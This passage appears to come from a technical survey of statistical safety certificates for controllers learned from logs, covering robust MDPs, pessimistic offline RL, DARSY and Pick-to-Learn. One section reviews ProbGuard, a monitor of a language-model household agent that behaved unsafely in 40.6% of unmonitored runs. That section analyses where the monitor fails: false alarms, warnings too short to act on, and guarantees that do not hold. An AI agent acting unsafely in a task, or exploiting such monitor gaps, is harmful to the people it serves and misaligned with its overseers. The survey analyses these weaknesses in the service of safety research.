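The differences are small here because there is only one undecided state and the worst outcome is always a crash. They can be much larger when most next states are about equally dangerous. Robust value iteration multiplies the misplaced probability by the actual difference in U between the next states, while the visit-weighted bound always counts the full radius.

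### A separate worst case at every state

The worst-case probabilities for each state-action pair are chosen independently of those for other pairs. This property, called rectangularity, lets the algorithm treat each pair separately. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) notes that rectangularity makes robust planning tractable but conservative, and proves that the general problem without it is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

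Part of the conservatism comes from ignoring how random errors cancel. For the earlier mission through 100 corridors, robust value iteration with Hoeffding's radii would return the extreme crash probability of 0.95.

The calculation can also ignore known relationships between probabilities. Suppose a gate is open with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. Half the missions fail if the gate is open, and the other half fail if it is closed. The overall failure probability is 0.5 for every value of p. Robust value iteration gives 0.6 because it uses p = 0.6 for the first half and p = 0.4 for the second. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), accounting for these relationships makes the result less conservative but harder to compute.

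Nature may also choose different probabilities on different visits to the same state, whereas in a system with constant dynamics they stay the same. This has no effect for the robot, because the highest crash probability is the worst choice on every leg. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* cites a proof that, for rewards over an infinite horizon, this freedom doesn't change the robust value if the controller and nature both base their choices only on the current state.

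Baheri and Wei measured the combined effect on a grid of 49 cells whose transition probabilities they knew. They built a shield from each of 100 independent logs of 12,000 runs. The certified limit on the risk averaged 0.074, while the exact worst-case risk averaged 0.008. Part of the gap is because they fix the number of samples per pair in advance and discard the rest. All 100 certificates were correct. If the true confidence were exactly 95%, all 100 would be correct less than 1% of the time, so the method is more cautious than its stated confidence implies.

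### How much data pessimistic planning needs

Rashidinejad et al. and Li et al. study planners that use the observed frequencies but subtract a penalty from the value of each state-action pair, with larger penalties for pairs with fewer visits. In both analyses, C* is the concentrability coefficient of the best controller, S is the number of states, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is T = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

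To come within ε of the best total reward, the method of Rashidinejad and colleagues needs on the order of S · C* · T⁵/ε² logged transitions, ignoring logarithms. Li and colleagues reduce this to S · C* · T³/ε², which is 10,000 times smaller when the effective horizon T is 100, and prove that no method can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithms. Using all the data in every round of the calculation, instead of a fresh batch each time, saves one factor of T, and basing the penalty on the variance of the next state's value, instead of its full range, saves the other.

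For a finite horizon H, when transition probabilities may change from step to step, Li and colleagues' method needs on the order of S · C* · H⁴/ε² transitions. Here ε is the error in a total reward that can be as large as H. With ε expressed as a fraction of H, the requirement falls to S · C* · H²/ε². A reachability probability never exceeds 1, so applying the H⁴ result to it directly overstates the data needed.

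The logs need to cover only the comparison controller well. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any controller is at most twice the penalties that controller would collect in the states and actions it visits, plus a small term for stopping the iteration early. This is the multi-step version of the pessimistic bound 2w(π*). If the logs cover a decent controller but not the best one, the planner still does nearly as well as the decent one. Li and colleagues note that the number of samples can be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the model. Most of the estimates can then be completely wrong, because the penalties keep the planner from relying on them.

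These results describe how the data requirement grows, but they do not reliably show how much data a particular task needs. Li and colleagues give a constant of about 3 million as sufficient for their proof. With that constant, their formula gives a requirement of about 200 billion transitions at 95% confidence for two states, an effective horizon of 10, perfect coverage and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible reward.

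### Near-optimality and safety

A near-optimal controller is not necessarily safe. If every corridor in the building had a crash probability of 0.2 per leg, even an optimal controller would crash on 89% of ten-leg missions, so a safety certificate has to limit the crash probability itself. A controller with an excellent certificate can also be useless. Baheri and Wei's shields always permit the agent to stop and hand over to a human, and a shield that permits nothing else has a certified risk of 0 but completes no tasks.

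A near-optimality guarantee requires the logs to cover a good controller, which the engineer usually can't confirm because the best controller is unknown. A certificate requires only correct intervals or penalties, so it stays valid when coverage is poor, though it becomes loose.

A pessimistic planner can provide both. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, if the penalties are large enough, the value their planner calculates is a lower bound on the true value of the controller it returns. But the penalties in their proof are too large for a log like the robot's. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a state-action pair would be as large as the whole range of values unless the pair had about 19,000 visits in each of 93 separate batches. Robust value iteration with Clopper-Pearson intervals gives a useful certificate for always-M from the existing 9,900 legs.

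### Planning without explicit conservatism

Pessimism keeps a controller close to what the logs support, which is a disadvantage if the logging policy was poor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains controllers for good average performance over many plausible models, represented by 100 neural networks trained on the same logs. The controller can use what has happened so far in a run to infer which model fits and adapt.

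The paper illustrates the advantage with a choice between two actions, repeated 100 times. One succeeds half the time, and the other never appears in the logs. A pessimistic planner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chooses the familiar action. The paper's controller briefly tries the unknown one and then keeps whichever works better. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic planner if the unknown action is bad, and much better if it is good.

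Many methods simulate only a few steps in a learned model because its errors accumulate, then add an estimate of all later rewards. Ni and colleagues found that these estimates become far too optimistic without penalties. Longer simulations give them less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, an estimate keeps 95% of its value after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. Their simulations often run for 64 to 512 steps and stop early when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data. When a stricter limit shortened the simulations, the average score on 12 walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

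On 33 datasets from simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, the method had the best average score on 7, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. On the 12 walking tasks, the best conservative method averaged 83.6. Adding a penalty raised scores on some datasets, including from 54.2 to 105.8 in one walking task, and lowered them on others.

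These results show that pessimism can reduce performance, especially if the logs contain few good actions. They don't bound the failure probability of any particular controller. A controller can perform well on average over plausible models and still crash often in the real environment, and agreement among neural networks is not a confidence bound. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing controllers in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for an engineer who has only a log.

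The method's adaptability is also less useful for safety, because a robot that tries S and returns to M after a crash has already failed its mission. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties where safety has priority.

An engineer can still use this approach to find a controller, because joint intervals remain valid however the search is done. A controller whose next action can depend on the whole run so far is difficult to certify directly. The engineer can instead certify the actions that a shield permits and let the controller adapt within them.

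## How tight the certificates are, and testing the controller directly

For the always-M controller, robust value iteration with Clopper-Pearson intervals gives an upper bound of 0.118 on the mission's crash probability, not far above the estimate of 0.096. But the robot's model has only one undecided state. For larger models, researchers measure how loose a certificate is by running the finished controller many times in a simulator and comparing its success rate with the certified lower bound.

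*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool and makes this comparison on 13 benchmark tasks. The systems have continuous states, such as position and speed, so the tool divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a state of an interval MDP. Each data point consists of a state, a control input and the next state.

Two points in the same cell can lead to different next states, even under the same random disturbance. The tool therefore needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart the next states can be relative to the distance between the starting points. It uses this constant to draw a box around each sampled next state, large enough to contain the next state from every point in the starting cell. A box that lies entirely within a cell counts towards both the lower and upper limits on the probability of that transition, while a box that only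 overlaps the cell counts towards the upper limit alone. The resulting Clopper-Pearson intervals all hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, and robust value iteration uses them to compute a controller and a lower bound on its success probability.

The following table shows some of the certified success probabilities. The last column is the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs of the controller built from 10,000 samples per state-action pair.

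| Task | States in the model | 1,000 samples per pair | 10,000 samples per pair | 100,000 samples per pair | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | 145 | 0.768 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 901 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.967 |

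### What drives the gap

In the mountain car task, a car needs many steps to reach the top of a hill. Most of the gap seems to come from events that never occurred in the data. For each state-action pair, DARSY uses a small first batch of samples to list the plausible next cells, and it treats every transition outside this list as a failure. Even if no later sample falls outside the list, the upper bound on the probability of such a transition stays above zero.

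DARSY splits its error budget of 0.001 over about 32 million intervals for this task. The upper limit on the probability of an event that never occurs in the samples is then about 0.025 with 1,000 samples, 0.0025 with 10,000 and 0.00025 with 100,000. A car that failed with this probability on each of 105 steps would succeed with probability 0.07, 0.770 or 0.974, close to the three certified values. The gap is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, falling from 0.230 with 10,000 to 0.026 with 100,000. The clean legs in corridor S cause the same problem, but here it recurs along the whole route.

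In these experiments every pair has the same number of samples, which is rare in logged data. If ten of the 105 steps went through pairs with only 100 samples and the rest through pairs with 10,000, the certified success probability would fall from 0.77 to about 0.07 by the same calculation.

On the pendulum, the certified probability falls when actions have more possible next cells. With bounded noise, an action has about 43 possible next cells on average, and the certified probability with 100,000 samples is 0.992. With Gaussian noise, the average is about 196 cells, and the bound falls to 0.622. Nature can move a little probability out of each favourable cell, and the small amounts add up. DARSY can group neighbouring cells into blocks and bound the total probability of each block, which raises the Gaussian bound to 0.743. On most other tasks, grouping changes the bound by a few percentage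 points or less.

A lower bound of 0 gives no information about the controller. The pendulum controller succeeded in 10.8% of simulated runs with 1,000 samples per pair and in 96.7% with 10,000, but its certified probability was 0 in both cases.

More samples don't help if the cells are too coarse. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) develops the method behind DARSY and tests it on a simulated car in a maze. With 200 million triples, 144 cells and 121 control inputs, or about 11,500 samples per cell and input, the bound was vacuous. Dividing each cell into nine subcells left only about 1,300 samples for each estimate but produced a useful bound. The boxes around the next states became smaller, and the controller could use a different input in each subcell. Nazeri and colleagues also simulated 100 runs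 and judged the controller safe in practice. Even if all 100 runs succeeded, they would show only that the controller's success probability is above about 0.96, at 95% confidence.

The stated 95% confidence for this model is too high. It accounts for only the 8,199 transitions in the final model, but the procedure calculates intervals for all 121 inputs in every subcell and keeps the most favourable input. As with the 20 side corridors, the error budget has to cover the rejected candidates too. There are up to 23 million intervals, and covering them all would make each one 25% to 60% wider. DARSY avoids this by dividing its error budget among the intervals for every input.

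In both studies, the researchers could start the system in any state. Nazeri and colleagues drew states and inputs uniformly, and Badings and colleagues started every sample at the centre of a cell. Badings and colleagues note that their method also works with a fixed dataset if the disturbances are independent draws. However, logs from another controller would contain no data on state-action pairs that controller never visited, and every transition probability for those pairs would have the interval [0, 1].

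### Warnings from a learned Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) use a learned model in *ProbGuard* to monitor an agent while it operates. They test the monitor on a household agent controlled by a language model and on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use one. The monitor describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain over these descriptions from 30 recorded runs per task. It then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

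The driving experiments covered seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The monitor warned before every violation, but the lead time varied widely. The researchers also measured how often the monitor warned in runs without a violation.

| Threshold for staying safe | Shortest average warning | Median | Longest average warning | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
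| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

The monitor gives its longest warnings at a threshold where it also raises an alarm in every safe run, so an alarm at that threshold is not evidence of danger. At the threshold with no false alarms, the warning in one scenario is 0.01 seconds, shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor's calculation takes.

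Without the monitor, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the monitor added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but task completion fell to 10.4%.

The error bound doesn't certify any of these measured results. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use the conditioning theorem to calculate how many traces would make the learned probability accurate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. In the driving models, the state stays the same on more than 99.9% of steps, so the theorem's error factor is between 10 million and 100 million and the required number of traces is impractical. A weaker guarantee for a single property would need between 185 and 1,016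 traces. The researchers used only 30, to find out whether the warnings are useful with little data.

Even with enough traces, the weaker guarantee wouldn't cover every warning. It relies on Bazille and colleagues' result that a learned chain reproduces the observed failure rate from the start of a run. But the monitor needs the failure probability from the current state, which few traces may have visited.

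The researchers record traces of the monitored agent itself before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards. The chain has no actions, so it combines the agent's choices with the environment's responses. If developers replace the language model, they have to collect new traces. A successful warning also changes the agent's behaviour, so the chain may no longer predict it well.

### Fresh runs of the finished controller

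An engineer who can run the new controller doesn't need a transition model, because the fraction of runs that succeed estimates the reachability probability directly. Budde and colleagues calculated with Hoeffding's bound that 18,445 samples are enough for an accuracy of ±0.01 at 95% confidence. Here each sample is a whole run with a yes-or-no outcome, so 18,445 runs are enough whatever the horizon or the number of states, although longer runs take more time.

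Far fewer runs can show that failures are uncommon. If 59 missions in a row end without a crash, the crash probability per mission is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. For the always-S controller, this test uses 590 legs. Bounding the crash probability of a single leg and compounding it over the 10 legs of a mission would take 584 clean legs, so testing whole missions has no advantage here.

Direct testing has the advantage when a mission depends on many separate estimates. Suppose each mission passes once through 100 different corridors. The direct test still needs 59 clean missions, which provide 59 legs per corridor. A state-by-state certificate would have to limit the crash probability in each corridor to about 0.0005, and each corridor would get a hundredth of the error budget. This would take about 14,800 clean legs per corridor, about 250 times as many as the direct test. However,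 the certificate's intervals would also cover any other controller that uses these corridors.

The mountain car results show a similar difference. With 7.5 billion sampled transitions, DARSY certifies a success probability of 0.770. The same controller succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs, which is enough to support a lower limit of 0.993 at the same 99.9% confidence. But that limit applies to one controller and one starting state, whereas DARSY gives a bound for every starting cell.

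Very rare failures are still hard to rule out, since showing that the failure probability is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. For tasks without a time limit, the engineer also needs a way to recognise when a run can no longer reach the target. Budde and colleagues note that this is easy in most verification models because runs that miss the target end in a single absorbing state.

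Software for this kind of test is not always reliable. In their survey, Budde and colleagues found ten tools that choose the number of runs to reach a required accuracy. Only two used a statistically sound method by default, and both used the less efficient Hoeffding bound.

Fresh runs avoid the gaps in the logging policy's data because the new controller visits each state as often as it will in use, provided the runs start under the same conditions as later missions. Each new controller needs a new test. The main drawback is that an unproven controller has to operate in the real system. If always-S crashed on 30% of missions, finding this out would probably take only a few missions, but would involve crashing the robot.

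Testing in a simulator avoids real crashes, but the certificate then applies only to the simulator. If the engineer builds the simulator from the logs, it has the same errors as the learned model. The always-S controller could complete a million simulated missions without a crash because the learned crash probability in S is 0. To transfer the result to the real robot, the engineer would again have to bound the difference between the simulator and the robot.

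### Reweighting logged runs

Another way to avoid a transition model is to reuse whole logged runs. For each step, the engineer divides the probability that the new controller would take the logged action by the probability that the logging policy took it. The product of these ratios is the run's weight. The average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new controller's expected outcome, provided the logging policy sometimes takes every action the new controller might take.

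The logging policy sends the robot into S on one leg in a hundred, so the product that weights a mission with ten legs in S is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Such a mission occurs only once in 10²⁰ missions. The 10,000 logged legs make up about 1,000 missions, so the logs almost certainly contain none. A shorter mission could count if it used only S and then crashed, but the logs contain no crashes in S. The estimates for success and failure would therefore both be 0, although every mission ends in one or the other.

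The per-state coverage ratio is only 100 because the learned model can combine legs from different missions, which reweighting whole runs can't do.

Reweighting works much better when the two controllers are similar. If the logging policy took the new controller's action 90% of the time, about 35% of ten-leg missions would match the new controller's choices on every leg, and each of those missions would have a weight of only 2.9.

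Unlike the learned model, the method stays correct if the recorded state omits something that affects later steps, as long as the logging policy's choices depend only on recorded information and known random draws. It would still fail if a dispatcher chose S after seeing that the corridor was empty. The engineer also needs to know the probability of every logged choice. The method still can't evaluate an action that the logging policy never takes, because no logged run shows its outcome.

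### Using the model only for design

An interval model can produce a good controller even if its intervals are too narrow to support a certificate. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model only to help design the controller, and certifies the controller with a different statistical bound using the same data.

Each data point consists of an initial state and the full sequence of disturbances during one run, such as the gusts that hit a drone. Pick-to-Learn works as follows:

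1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training set.
2. Run the controller on every data point outside the training set.
3. If it fails on any of them, move one failure into the training set and design a new controller from that set.
4. Repeat until the controller succeeds on all the remaining data points.

If the final training set contains k of the N data points, the other N − k have acted as a test that the controller passed. They are not an ordinary test set, because the algorithm used them to decide which points to learn from. The bound accounts for this choice. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's failure probability is at most ε, the solution between k/N and 1 of

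(δ/N) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)^(−(N − m)) = 1,

where m runs from k to N − 1 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The bound is tightest when the algorithm needs only a few data points for the design. It doesn't depend on the number of states or on whether the interval model is correct.

Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that has 64 steps to reach its goal without entering unsafe areas. With 50 disturbance sequences and 99.2% confidence, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability above 64% on average over 100 repetitions. The conventional certificate, from an interval model built with the same data, averaged 38%. Pick-to-Learn used intervals with a confidence level of only 50% internally, which made the design less cautious. The resulting controllers also succeeded more often in simulation, especially when there were few sequences.

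By the formula, a bound of 64% corresponds to about six or seven training sequences. If the engineer already had a controller and it succeeded on 50 fresh sequences, the same confidence level would give a lower limit of about 91%. However, designing that controller would have required other data.

This certificate is also loose. In a simpler control problem with 128 data points, the average certified probability of exceeding a cost limit was 0.294, while the measured probability was 0.164.

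In the experiments, the engineer has to replay the same disturbances with each new candidate controller, which requires data that ordinary logs often lack. This is possible for the drone because its dynamics are known and the wind adds to its motion in a known way. The delivery robot's logs can't be replayed, because a logged leg in corridor M doesn't show what would have happened if the robot had gone into S at that moment. Nazeri and colleagues likewise consider separate access to the disturbances often unrealistic, so their method uses only observed transitions.

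The data points must also be independent draws from the same distribution as future runs, although disturbances within a run may depend on one another. If the wind doesn't depend on where the drone flies, recordings made under another controller are just as useful, even if that controller never flew the drone through some areas. But if gusts are stronger between buildings that the old controller avoided, the recordings don't represent the wind the drone will meet there under the new controller, and the certificate no longer holds.
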